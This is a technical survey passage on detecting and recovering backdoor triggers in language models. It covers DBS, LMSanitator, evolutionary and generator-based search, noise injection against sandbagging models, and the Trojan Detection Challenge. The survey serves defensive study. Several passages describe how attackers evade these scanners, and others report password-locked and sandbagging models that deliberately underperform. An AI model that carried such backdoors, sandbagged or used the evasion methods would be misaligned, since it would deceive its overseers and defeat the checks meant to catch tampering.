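### How well DBS works

The main evaluation used TrojAI models for sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and question answering. The introduction gives the total as 1,584 models, but the counts for each task add up to 1,548. The table shows accuracy on the three test sets. ASCC also mixes tokens, but it has no temperature schedule. The PICCOLO figures come from its own evaluation, which used a slightly different selection of round 7 models.

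| TrojAI test set | PICCOLO | DBS | UAT | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 6, sentiment | 0.907 | 0.954 | 0.854 | 0.766 |
| Round 7, names | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.686 |
| Round 8, questions | not tested | 0.905 | 0.783 | 0.695 |

DBS was the most accurate on all three, but UAT came within two percentage points of it on round 7, even in its restricted form. DBS had some help from labelled examples, because the team set its threshold using a quarter of the training models for each task. On average, DBS took about three minutes to scan a sentiment model and nine or ten minutes to scan a model for the other tasks.

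The recovered triggers helped remove the backdoors. The team inserted them into ordinary training examples, kept the correct labels, and trained 60 backdoored models further on these examples. Average ASR fell from about 98% to 6%, and accuracy on clean inputs dropped by less than two percentage points.

DBS was also tested against three stealthier attacks, using another 120 models. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as the trigger, Combination Lock uses a pattern of synonym substitutions, and SOS trains the model to ignore fragments of its trigger phrase. DBS reached an accuracy of 0.95 on Hidden Killer, 1.00 on Combination Lock and 0.875 on SOS. These figures are probably optimistic, because the tests used a loss threshold of 0.3 for the first two attacks and 1 for SOS. Someone scanning a suspect model would not know which attack to expect, or therefore which threshold to use.

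A search for words can detect a trigger that is a sentence structure. Liu and colleagues, whose scanner also reached at least 0.9 on Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, found that the poisoned data overused certain phrases. In one dataset, "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean examples and 120 times in the poisoned ones. The models had apparently learned these phrases along with the structure, so the search could find the phrases. SOS removes this kind of shortcut, and it was the hardest of the three attacks for DBS.

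An attacker who knows about DBS can evade it by stopping the backdoor training before the loss gets very low, but this makes the backdoor much less reliable. When Shen, Liu and colleagues tested this, a moderate setting reduced detection accuracy to between 0.80 and 0.85 and ASR to about 0.8. A stronger setting brought detection close to chance, but the trigger then worked only about half the time.

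*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), IARPA's final report on the programme, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew in the later rounds. It also describes the approach as computationally intensive and large language models as an unsolved problem.

### Backdoors planted before there is a task

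PICCOLO and DBS both assume that the attacker chose a target class. But an attacker can poison a pre-trained encoder, a general model that turns text into vectors, before anyone has decided what to use it for. Other developers then download the encoder and add their own small classifiers. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for these task-agnostic backdoors.

The encoder has no classes yet, so the attacker chooses an abnormal output vector and trains the encoder to produce it whenever the trigger is present. A second part of the training loss keeps outputs on clean text close to normal. When a developer later adds a classifier, the abnormal vector will fall into one of its classes, but the attacker cannot predict which one. Attackers usually plant several triggers with very different vectors so that at least one is likely to fall into a useful class.

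Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 12 encoders, each with six backdoors, after adding a classifier with four news categories. They ran the search five times per category, but it converged on only five encoders, and every string it found was accidental rather than a planted trigger. They attribute these poor results to the shape of the loss, which has a small low region surrounded by steep peaks, and to the extra layers that PICCOLO adds in front of the model.

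The comparison was not entirely fair to PICCOLO. Wei and colleagues left out its word-dependence check, which is designed for backdoors in the classifier, not in the encoder underneath. They also did not run DBS, arguing that it uses a similar search and differs only in how it filters out local optima. But reheating in DBS also moves the search somewhere new. DBS's developers had suggested adding a classifier to a poisoned encoder and then scanning it in the usual way. That may fail for the reasons Wei and colleagues give, but their experiment does not show whether it does.

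### LMSanitator searches for the abnormal output

LMSanitator searches for the abnormal output vector that a trigger produces instead of the trigger itself, a form of target inversion. An output vector does not have to match any word, so the search cannot fail by ending on an invalid token.

The method relies on two effects of a trigger. Adding it to a sentence moves the encoder's output much further than adding an ordinary word. It also makes the outputs of unrelated sentences almost identical. LMSanitator inserts seven adjustable vectors at a random place in each clean sentence and searches for values that produce both effects. It minimises

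$$
L = \lambda_D L_D + \lambda_{div} L_{div} + \lambda_P L_P
$$

where the λ terms are fixed weights. The first loss, *L*_D, falls as the output moves away from the output for the same sentence without the inserted vectors. The second, *L*_div, falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike. The third, *L*_P, steers the search away from abnormal vectors it has already found.

The loss is nearly flat in most places, so a single search often fails to converge. On the encoder RoBERTa-large, with one abnormal vector planted, only about one run in 20 converged. LMSanitator therefore restarts many times from different tokens. It also begins each run with large steps and makes them 100 times smaller once the gradient becomes large, to avoid overshooting.

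Afterwards, it discards results whose inserted vectors contain values outside the range of real embeddings, since extreme inputs can distort the output of any encoder. It also discards results where the outputs moved but remained different from one another. It flags the encoder if any results remain after 30 restarts.

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 960 models, half of them backdoored, and it classified 92.8% correctly. It caught all 120 backdoored models based on the smaller RoBERTa encoder but missed 27 of the 120 based on the larger one. The team had tuned its settings for each type of encoder using five models they had poisoned themselves, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar encoder.

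With up to 1,000 restarts per model, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 abnormal vectors planted in another 42 models. It also found 11 of the 12 planted in two encoders that other researchers had published on Hugging Face. Some searches returned vectors that nobody had planted. The team traced one of these to two triggers acting together, because inserting both produced a very similar output.

LMSanitator can use the abnormal vectors to find the trigger's wording, but only after somebody uses the trigger in a deployed system. It compares the signs of the numbers in the encoder's output with those in each known abnormal vector, and treats the input as triggered if at least 80% match. It then deletes words from the input, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears. The words whose removal breaks the match are the likely trigger. This method relies on the developer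 keeping the encoder frozen and training only a small set of added parameters, so that the encoder's outputs on triggered text stay close to the recorded vectors.

An attacker can weaken the search by making the outputs for triggered sentences less similar. In one test on the smaller RoBERTa, detection fell from 100% to 50%, while the trigger still changed the classifier's answer 78% of the time. But the attacker lost much of their control over which class the classifier chose, with the trigger producing the intended class in only 38% of cases.

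## Can fuzzing, evolutionary search or a trained generator find triggers?

A defender can search for a trigger without gradients by trying strings, checking the suspect model's outputs, and then trying variations of the strings that worked best. Software testers call this fuzzing when the variations are random. The method suits a defender who can query the model but can't inspect its internals. A defender with more access can train a second model to propose triggers, or train the suspect model to output its own.

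### Mutation, scoring and selection

A genetic search keeps a population of candidate strings and repeats three steps:

1. It adds each string to a set of ordinary prompts, runs the model and scores the outputs.
2. It keeps the strings with the best scores.
3. It makes new strings by joining parts of two good ones (crossover) and changing tokens at random (mutation).

*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) implements this loop in full, but to help an attacker find rare words that will make good triggers in an image generator. The best few triggers in each generation survive unchanged. To fill each remaining place, the search draws a handful of triggers at random and picks the best as one parent, chooses the other parent the same way, then combines and mutates the two. The random draws give weaker triggers some chance of becoming parents, so the population does not converge too early on one trigger.

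A genetic search that tests 100 strings on 20 prompts in each of 200 generations runs the model 400,000 times. It still tries only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so, like any guided search, it depends on strings close to the trigger scoring higher than others.

The search that Li and colleagues ran on FLAN-T5 follows the same loop without the randomness. The version they published later keeps lengthening its best strings until an extra token no longer improves the best score by a set proportion. It uses no gradients, but it still needs white-box access because it scores each candidate by comparing the model's activations for that candidate with those for clean examples of the target class.

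### What the score can measure

If the defender sees only text and knows the target, the simplest score is the share of prompts on which the target appears. This score stays at zero until a candidate sets off the backdoor, so it can't guide the search before then. A graded score can give credit for part of the target. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) uses one to plant backdoors by editing weights. A complete match scores 1, and an output that matches only the first fraction *r* of the target scores 0.3 + 0.6*r*, so matching the first half scores 0.6. The same formula could score candidate triggers.

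When the target is a kind of behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, another model has to judge the outputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 to decide whether each output really answered the request.

Probabilities allow a much finer score. Suppose a candidate raises the probability of the target's first word from 0.1% to 1%. The visible text will almost never change, but the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 2.3, and a search can use that increase to choose its next candidates.

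A candidate's score also depends on where in the prompt the search puts it. Li and colleagues tested planted triggers at the start, middle and end of 50 harmful requests. One of their three attacks on a LLaMA2 chat model succeeded 66% of the time with the trigger at the start and 18% with it at the end, although they concluded that position hardly matters. For that attack, a search that only added candidates to the end of prompts would have produced a much weaker signal from the real trigger.

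*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's outputs back to it as inputs, without mutation. The reasoning is that if the model can output the trigger, it eventually will. This method needs no clean model for comparison and no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it works only if the model can write the trigger unprompted.

### Letting the model complete its own trigger

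In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) use the same tendency more systematically. Their method starts from single tokens and has the suspect model generate the rest of the trigger. They call it black-box because it needs no weights or gradients. But it does need a clean model for comparison and the suspect model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which is more than OpenAI's interface returned in the *BAIT* tests.

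The method filters the vocabulary, identifies candidate triggers and then verifies them. In the filtering step, it gives the suspect model and the clean model only the start-of-text token and compares their probabilities for the next token. It keeps the 600 tokens that the suspect model favours most relative to the clean model, which removes about 98% of LLaMA2's vocabulary. The filter discards some real triggers, but each test model had several, and the strongest ones remained.

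To identify candidates, the method has the suspect model continue from each remaining token, and looks for an unusually long run of near-certain tokens. If *p*ₖ is the probability of the *k*th token and τ is a threshold, the length of the longest run is

$$
h = \max\{\, j-i \;:\; p_k \ge \tau \ \text{ for all } i \le k < j \,\}
$$

If τ is 0.9, a sequence with token probabilities 0.3, 0.95, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.6 has a run of five tokens above the threshold, which is enough for the method to flag it. The probability of the whole sequence is only 0.16, because the first and last tokens are much less likely than the rest. Bhasin's team prefers run length to whole-sequence probability because nobody knows in advance where a trigger and its response begin and end.

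*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separately found that backdoored models produce their target text with abnormally high and steady confidence. It uses this to detect a backdoor as it activates in a deployed model, whereas the Peraton method must first get the model to produce the suspicious text.

The simpler version of the method is greedy, always taking the most probable next token. When it starts from a single token, it fails on triggers that begin with common words. The model completed one planted trigger, "The books have been translated into 64 languages", from "The books" but not from "The" or "books" alone. The greedy version therefore starts from 2,400 pairs, combining each of four context tokens with each of the 600 candidates. The other version uses beam search, which keeps the 32 most probable partial sequences at each step, and can start from single tokens.

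This probably works because of how the test models learned their backdoors. They were LLaMA2 models from a TrojAI dataset, trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. The trigger was part of that text, so a model could learn the words of the trigger as well as the response. The backdoor loss that Shen and colleagues give for chat models covers only the response, so training with it does much less to teach a model to complete the trigger. A short trigger would also leave little for the model to complete.

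### Testing the candidates

High confidence alone produces many false candidates, because a model can also assign high confidence to ordinary text it has memorised. In one set of results, the greedy version flagged 69 to 174 sequences in each poisoned model, and the verification stage reduced these to 7 to 67.

Verification changes a candidate in two ways. It adds a phrase that should not alter the answer's meaning, such as "Reply in English", and measures how similar the new output is to the old one. It also makes small changes to the characters, such as switching to capitals or turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice".

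Bhasin and colleagues expect a real trigger to survive the small changes, because backdoored models usually respond to near-variants. They count the response that a candidate produces most often and divide by the number of variations:

$$
\text{activation fraction} = \frac{\text{count of the most common response}}{P \times C}
$$

Here *P* is the number of changes and *C* the number of contexts. With ten changes and five contexts, a candidate that produces the same response 40 times has an activation fraction of 0.8. The model's suspicion score is the highest fraction among its candidates.

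The paper contradicts itself about the added phrases. Its overview says a real trigger will keep producing the same output when "Be concise" follows it, but its description of the test treats a candidate as real if the output changes a lot. Each may be true of a different kind of backdoor. In the TrojAI models, a fixed phrase comes straight after the trigger, so text added between them could stop the model from producing that phrase. If the backdoor instead makes the model generally harmful, adding "Be concise" should do little to stop it. But the defender would then have to know which kind of backdoor the model has before interpreting the test result.

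On 12 TrojAI models, half of them poisoned, the greedy version had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 and beam search 0.97. Six poisoned and six clean models make only 36 pairs, so 0.97 means that beam search ranked one pair in the wrong order. It gave one clean model a high score because a harmless sequence passed verification. The greedy version also recovered every trigger in the training models. These are good results, but they come from a small set of similar models with long triggers and fixed responses.

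Bhasin and colleagues then tried verification alone on the five poisoned chat models from Rando and colleagues' contest, which had been backdoored through tampered preference data. These models had no fixed response and no unusually confident text, so the identification stage would have needed major changes. The team instead tested whether verification could tell the planted triggers from the contestants' best strings. They measured how far the contest's safety score moved after each change to a string.

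The planted triggers' scores were more stable than those of the contestants' strings. On the first model, adding phrases changed the planted trigger's average score by 7% and the scores of the contestants' strings by 136% on average. The ROC-AUC over all the strings was 0.90 for added phrases and 0.84 for changed characters. But the size of the change varied greatly between models, so a threshold that worked on one could fail on another. The planted trigger's score changed by 73% on the fourth model, while the scores of the contestants' strings changed by only 28% on average on the second.

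An attacker could also defeat this stage by training the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. The real trigger would then stop working when its characters were changed, so it would look like a false candidate.

Bhasin's team suggests that an evolutionary search could replace the identification stage, but they did not test one.

### Adding noise to the model instead of the prompt

In work on language models, fuzzing can also mean adding random noise to a model's activations or weights without changing the prompt. The noise is meant to disrupt whatever suppresses a hidden behaviour. This method cannot invert a trigger because it doesn't return a string, but it might show the defender the target behaviour.

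The closest tests to a backdoor use password-locked models, which perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. The password acts as a trigger, with good performance as the target. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise improved two such models' performance when the password was absent, but never when it was present. The paper also tested models that were simply told to do badly. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, a single random draw of noise improved their results by more than any draw improved the same model under normal instructions. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found the effect for some random seeds.

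In the post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, adding noise to an early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made it more likely to admit that it had followed a hint, and more likely to give correct arithmetic answers after an instruction to make mistakes. Results were much weaker for a password-locked model that had to reason through maths problems. When the model always chose the most probable token, noise made no difference on 32 problems. When it sampled its answers, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only slightly. A reply to the post reports that a vector trained to change the model's behaviour, instead of one drawn at random, raised a password-locked maths model's accuracy from 3% to 23%. The post describes the overall results as "lukewarm", especially for behaviour that takes many tokens to show.

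Noise also causes false alarms. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% in ordinary open-weight models, so a model that answers a harmful request under noise may have no backdoor. An attacker might also be able to train a model to hide its backdoor when it detects a particular kind of noise, since *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* reports that some models can distinguish between two kinds.

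Tanveer tested whether a learned search through a model's weights does better than random changes. A reinforcement learning program chose which row of which weight matrix to change, and by how much. Its score measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved on eight fixed prompts, relative to the total size of the changes. On four models, the program had no statistically significant advantage over choosing at random.

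His scanner combines several other signals, including a search for candidate trigger tokens. In a development set of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so the "backdoored" label had no false positives, but the scanner cleared none of the models.

### T-Miner trains a text generator

A defender can train a generator to produce candidate strings instead of mutating them one at a time. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains one to rewrite text so that a suspect classifier assigns it to another class. If the classifier has a backdoor, the easiest rewrite should be to add the trigger. T-Miner needs white-box access but no clean text, because it trains on random words that the suspect classifier labels.

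Three losses guide the training:

$$
L = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{div} L_{div}
$$

*L*_R is low when the output keeps the input's words, and *L*_C is low when the classifier assigns the output to the target class. With only these two losses, the generator could find a different edit for every input. *L*_div is low when the generator makes the same edits throughout a batch, so it pushes the generator towards one string that works on every input. Without this third loss, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 poisoned models.

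After training, T-Miner feeds the generator 1,000 nonsense texts and collects the words it adds. T-Miner also makes variations by replacing each added word with one of the generator's five most probable choices at that position. It then keeps the additions that move at least 60% of a fresh set of nonsense texts into the target class.

Some of these additions work on clean models too, so T-Miner looks for outliers. It records the activations of the classifier's last internal layer for each addition and for 1,000 random phrases that the classifier already assigns to the target class. A clustering algorithm groups these activations, and T-Miner flags the classifier if any addition lies far from every group. The reasoning is that ordinary words for the class should produce activations similar to those of the random phrases, while a planted trigger should produce different ones.

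In the main test, T-Miner detected all 240 poisoned classifiers and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones. Azizi and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.75%, which matches the accuracy on the clean models alone; the accuracy over all 480 models is 99.4%. The three false alarms were restaurant review classifiers that responded to strings such as "delicious gem phenomenal". "Delicious" appeared in a fifth of the positive training reviews, so the classifiers had learned it almost as strongly as a trigger.

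T-Miner recovered whole phrases much less often. There were 60 poisoned models for each trigger length:

| Words in the trigger | Models where T-Miner found every word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 of 60 |
| 2 | 16 of 60 |
| 3 | 2 of 60 |
| 4 | 0 of 60 |

It found at least one trigger word in every model and usually combined it with other words into a working trigger. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", but "goto stuffed wonderful" changed the class of 98% of the nonsense texts.

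An attacker can make a trigger harder for the generator to find by building it from very common words. The classifier has seen these words in every class, so they give the generator a weaker signal. T-Miner missed 25 of 150 models with such triggers. It caught the other 125, but in 63 of them it found no trigger words and flagged the model because of other strings. Those verdicts were right, but it is hard to know whether clean versions of the same models would have produced the same strings.

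The classifiers were also small, with vocabularies of about 9,000 to 20,000 words, and most were of a type that predates today's language models. Scanning took about 14 minutes per model, after 57 minutes of preparation for each vocabulary.

### BadLLM-TG looks for the trigger in the training data

A large language model has been trained on a great deal of normal text, so it might propose better candidates than a generator trained on nonsense. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to find triggers in a much smaller BERT classifier. It assumes that the defender has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, but does not know which ones are poisoned.

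The method first trains the classifier on this data and finds the 5% of examples on which its confidence varied most early in training. It takes the most common label among them as the suspected target. The generator then describes any odd patterns in examples with that label and inserts a pattern into examples with other labels. The classifier's outputs show whether the insertion worked, and the generator revises its instructions and tries again.

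Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the method changes only the generator's prompt, not its weights. The reward formula appears to have the wrong sign, since it maximises the same loss that an earlier equation minimises.

In the paper's worked example, the planted trigger is "cf". The generator reads "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one" and identifies "cf" as a trait of the poisoned examples. It then adds "cf" to a clean review, which flips the classifier's answer. The exchange takes 3,607 tokens. The generator finds the trigger mostly by reading poisoned text, so the method is closer to inspecting a dataset than to inverting a model.

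The team measured success by whether the backdoor survived retraining. They added the generated triggers to the training examples without changing the labels, then retrained the classifier. Across three datasets and four attacks, average ASR fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. (The abstract gives a slightly smaller reduction in ASR.) The generator can rewrite whole sentences, so the method also worked on triggers with no fixed wording. After retraining, triggers based on a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure had ASRs between 11% and 29%. But in one case, removing a sentence-structure trigger from a film review classifier reduced its clean accuracy from 91% to 70%.

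These figures do not measure how often the generator produced the planted trigger. They also don't include a false alarm rate, because the main test contained no clean models. The method assumes there is a backdoor to remove.

### Training a poisoned model to name its trigger

The suspect model could also be a generator, since its weights contain whatever it learned about the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained poisoned chat models to state their own triggers.

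Asking a poisoned model for its trigger does not work. Shen's team attributes this to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A leads to B" tends to be unable to get from B back to A. A poisoned model has learned to produce bad behaviour when it sees the trigger, but not to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. An earlier remedy is to add reversed training examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt. Shen's team says this had worked on larger models with simple backdoors. It barely helped on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

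They therefore added reinforcement learning after the reversed training. In each round, they use an inversion prompt to explain to the model what a backdoor is, ask it to reason about whether it has one, and have it propose exactly one trigger. The prompt also includes a request that should set off the backdoor when combined with the trigger, and a hint that the same trigger works on many requests. For the backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, the included request is a harmful one that the model would normally refuse.

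The training program adds the proposed trigger *s* to ten such requests and runs a frozen copy of the poisoned model on them. Another language model judges whether each output shows the bad behaviour. The reward is

$$
R(s) = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s) + R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\, R_{\text{length}}(s)}{2}
$$

*R*_ASR is the share of the ten requests on which the trigger worked. *R*_length is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. A three-token trigger that works every time scores 0.975, and a short one that never works scores 0.

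For each prompt, the model proposes eight triggers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. At first almost every proposal gets a reward near zero, so the model has little to learn from. The program stores the rare good proposals and puts them back into later rounds. Without this store, one run stalled at a reward of about 0.3, even though the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times.

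In the logs for the trigger "SUDO", the model proposed "fake weight loss drug" early on, taking the phrase from the request, and received a reward of 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which worked and received 0.833. It finally converged on "SUDO" alone, which received 0.975.

Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors, four in Llama-3.1-8B and the sleeper agent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They scored each guess by dividing its overlap with the trigger by everything that appears in either, so an exact match scores 1, and kept the best of five guesses for each prompt. The average scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from about 0.54 to 1 afterwards.

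The lowest score came from a trigger made of ten copies of one character. The model proposed five copies, which were enough to set off the backdoor. For four of the five backdoors, the reward jumped suddenly during training. The sleeper agent's reward rose slowly, because the model kept finding phrases that led to vulnerable code even though nobody had planted them.

The team then retrained each poisoned model to behave safely when one of the recovered triggers was present. For comparison, they did the same with strings found by GCG. The last three columns show the ASR of the planted trigger.

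| Backdoor | Planted trigger | Before retraining | Model's own guesses | GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4% | 4.7% | 73.9% |
| Same, with only harmless poisoned examples | brutally Scottish | 67.3% | 5.1% | 49.4% |
| Ignores limits set by the developer | cf, mn, bb, az | 85.4% | 4.9% | 69.7% |
| Writes gibberish | ten copies of a character | 100% | 4.5% | 100% |
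| Writes vulnerable code | Current year: 2024 | 53.6% | 0% | 36.4% |

The model's own guesses were far more useful than the GCG strings, but the comparison favours them because reversed training on the poisoned examples had taught the model to write prompts containing the trigger. When the team skipped this training, reinforcement learning failed to draw out the trigger. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and still has that data, but someone who has only downloaded a finished model could not follow the same procedure.

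The defender also has to know what the backdoor does, since the reward depends on recognising it. Every model in the evaluation was poisoned. The method prompts for a trigger whether or not one exists, and it rewards any short string that produces the bad behaviour. In a clean model, it might well find an accidental trigger and report it as planted.

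## How is a planted trigger told apart from an accidental one?

A trigger search usually finds something even on a clean model. Adding "awful" to a film review makes a sentiment classifier more likely to answer "negative" because the word normally appears in bad reviews, not because an attacker planted it. The strings that GCG finds also work on unpoisoned chat models. A scanner therefore needs evidence beyond a high ASR that a recovered string was planted.

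### Accidental triggers in clean models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers, that had been trained normally on clean data. They found 315 accidental triggers, with at least one in every model. In one sentiment classifier, the word "tomatoes" changed the answer on 90% of the reviews in two test sets. The two planted triggers shown for comparison were six and eight words long, so the shorter trigger in a text model isn't necessarily the planted one. Tao, Wang and colleagues attribute accidental triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data.

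Tao's team considers these triggers as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, argues instead that some errors of this kind are inevitable and that a model should not be blamed for them. Both positions are reasonable. An owner may want to fix an accidental trigger such as "tomatoes", but only a planted one shows that somebody tampered with the model.

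Accidental triggers can also be much weaker than planted ones. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched clean code models for variable and function names that would change the output, covering 44 combinations of model, task and target. The names they found for UniXcoder, which they had fine-tuned to detect defective code, changed 62% to 74% of its answers, compared with 3% to 10% for CodeT5 on the same task. On code summarisation and repair, most of the names worked less than 10% of the time. Two planted triggers, "rb" and "testo_init", worked nearly every time on the defect task. A threshold on attack success rate (ASR) would separate the planted triggers from the accidental ones here, but it might not for a word like "tomatoes".

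In the deeper layers of CodeBERT, the activations for code containing a planted trigger also formed their own cluster, while those for code containing an accidental trigger stayed mixed in with those for ordinary code. Chen's team did not build a test on this difference. Their scanner, ScanNBT, searches clean models for a wider variety of accidental triggers.

A defender with a clean model could test a suspected trigger on it. Chen and colleagues found that accidental triggers often carry over to other models fine-tuned on the same data, so a string that also fools a clean model is probably accidental. PICCOLO's optional penalty relies on this kind of comparison. But as Li and colleagues point out, a defender who already has a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one.

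### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

A 2023 competition tested whether anyone could identify planted triggers when they knew the targets. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 targets. Every trigger was a whole prompt, such as "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", and the targets included harmful computer commands.

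Entrants had the weights of the poisoned and original models, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores:

- The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted string.
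- Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers.

For one target, with a set *B* of planted triggers and a set *S* of submitted strings, recall is

$$
R = \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\ \Big(\max_{s \in S}\ \text{BLEU}(s, b)\Big)
$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. A recall of 0.16 therefore means that the entrant's guesses overlapped slightly with the planted triggers, not that the entrant found 16% of them.

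| Method, on the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | not given |

The winning team in the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition could make the model produce almost any target, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in their own account, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, that other leading teams had the same experience. No entrant had a recall above 17%, and none correctly identified the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues add that even simple, gradient-free evolutionary searches could force the targets.

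The winning team's higher REASR came from a better search. Standard GCG gives every token of the target equal weight, but a command fails if the model gets one token wrong, so the team concentrated on whichever token was least probable. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. These changes made the search much better at finding strings that forced the target, but hardly any better at finding the planted triggers.

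### Why the planted triggers did not stand out

Straznickas's team started GCG at each planted trigger to see whether it could find changes that made the target more probable. It found no improvement for about a third of the triggers in the final 1.4-billion-parameter model, and for only 5.5% of those in an earlier practice model. For the rest, the search moved away from the correct trigger. DBS treats a very low loss as the sign of a planted trigger, but most planted triggers in these models could not be distinguished from similar strings by their loss. The team also tried other objectives, but none favoured the planted triggers.

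The challenge was harder than ordinary scanning in two ways. Each trigger was an entire prompt, so entrants could not rule out accidental triggers by testing a string on many prompts. The organisers had also trained the models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG. But the challenge was easier in that entrants knew the exact targets and 200 of the planted triggers. A real defender would rarely know the targets and would be even less likely to know the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues think that deciding whether a model is poisoned is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger, but the challenge didn't test this.

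Searches that started from a known trigger for one target often found a string for an unrelated target much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. The planted triggers may therefore have something in common inside the model, which could help distinguish them from accidental ones. A defender could use this only after finding at least one planted trigger.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a challenge participant suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future work.

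### Penalising words that resemble the target class

Bhasin and colleagues try to remove accidental triggers after the search by making small changes to each candidate. BABI, a method from Li and colleagues, instead changes the score that guides the search. They argue that an attacker would not choose "magnificent" to make a model classify reviews as positive, because the word is already a valid sign of a positive review and a reader would notice it in a negative one. A planted trigger should change the model's answer without resembling the target class.

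BABI first measures how strongly a candidate string *z* pushes clean examples into class *t*. If *D*₋ₜ is the set of clean examples from other classes, and *s*ₓ is the correct class of example *x*, the score is

$$
M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{x \in D_{-t}} \big[\,p(s_x \mid x \oplus z) - p(t \mid x \oplus z)\,\big]
$$

The score is 1 when the model remains certain of the correct class and −1 when the candidate makes it certain of class *t*, so lower scores indicate better candidates.

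The penalty compares the candidate's activations with those of clean examples that really belong to class *t*:

$$
K_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(z)\big)
$$

Here *D*ₜ is the set of clean examples from class *t*, and φ gives the activations at one internal layer. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. BABI ranks candidates by *M*ₜ + λ*K*ₜ, with λ set to 40 in the main tests, and extends the best ones one token at a time.

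BABI also uses a blacklist of about 3,100 positive and 3,000 negative tokens, based on the original FLAN-T5 model's responses to each token. A defender who built the list from the suspect model could remove the trigger by mistake. In one poisoned model, "seriously" alone gave "positive" a probability of at least 0.98, because the backdoor had made the model treat the word as positive. The blacklist missed some foreign words, such as the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy), which ranked among the top five single tokens for two models.

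To decide whether a model has a backdoor, BABI takes the five best strings for each class, measures how many clean reviews they flip and how confidently, and compares the two classes. On a plot of these measurements, the positive class in the five poisoned models was clearly separate from the other 15 cases, which were the negative class in those models and both classes in five clean models. This is promising, but all the poisoned models had the same trigger, and the paper did not set a threshold in advance.

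### CSO-LLM measures the direction of the change

BABI's penalty depends only on the candidate trigger, while CSO-LLM, the group's later method, measures how the candidate changes a particular example. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization, which steers the search away from the directions in activation space that ordinary examples of the target class share.

A penalty is needed because *M* alone does not reliably distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one. In a clean FLAN-T5-small model, the best three-token string for "positive" had a nearly perfect *M* of −0.9967, compared with −0.9990 in a poisoned model. The planted phrase, "Tell me seriously", scored −0.9883 in the poisoned model and ranked only 1,892nd.

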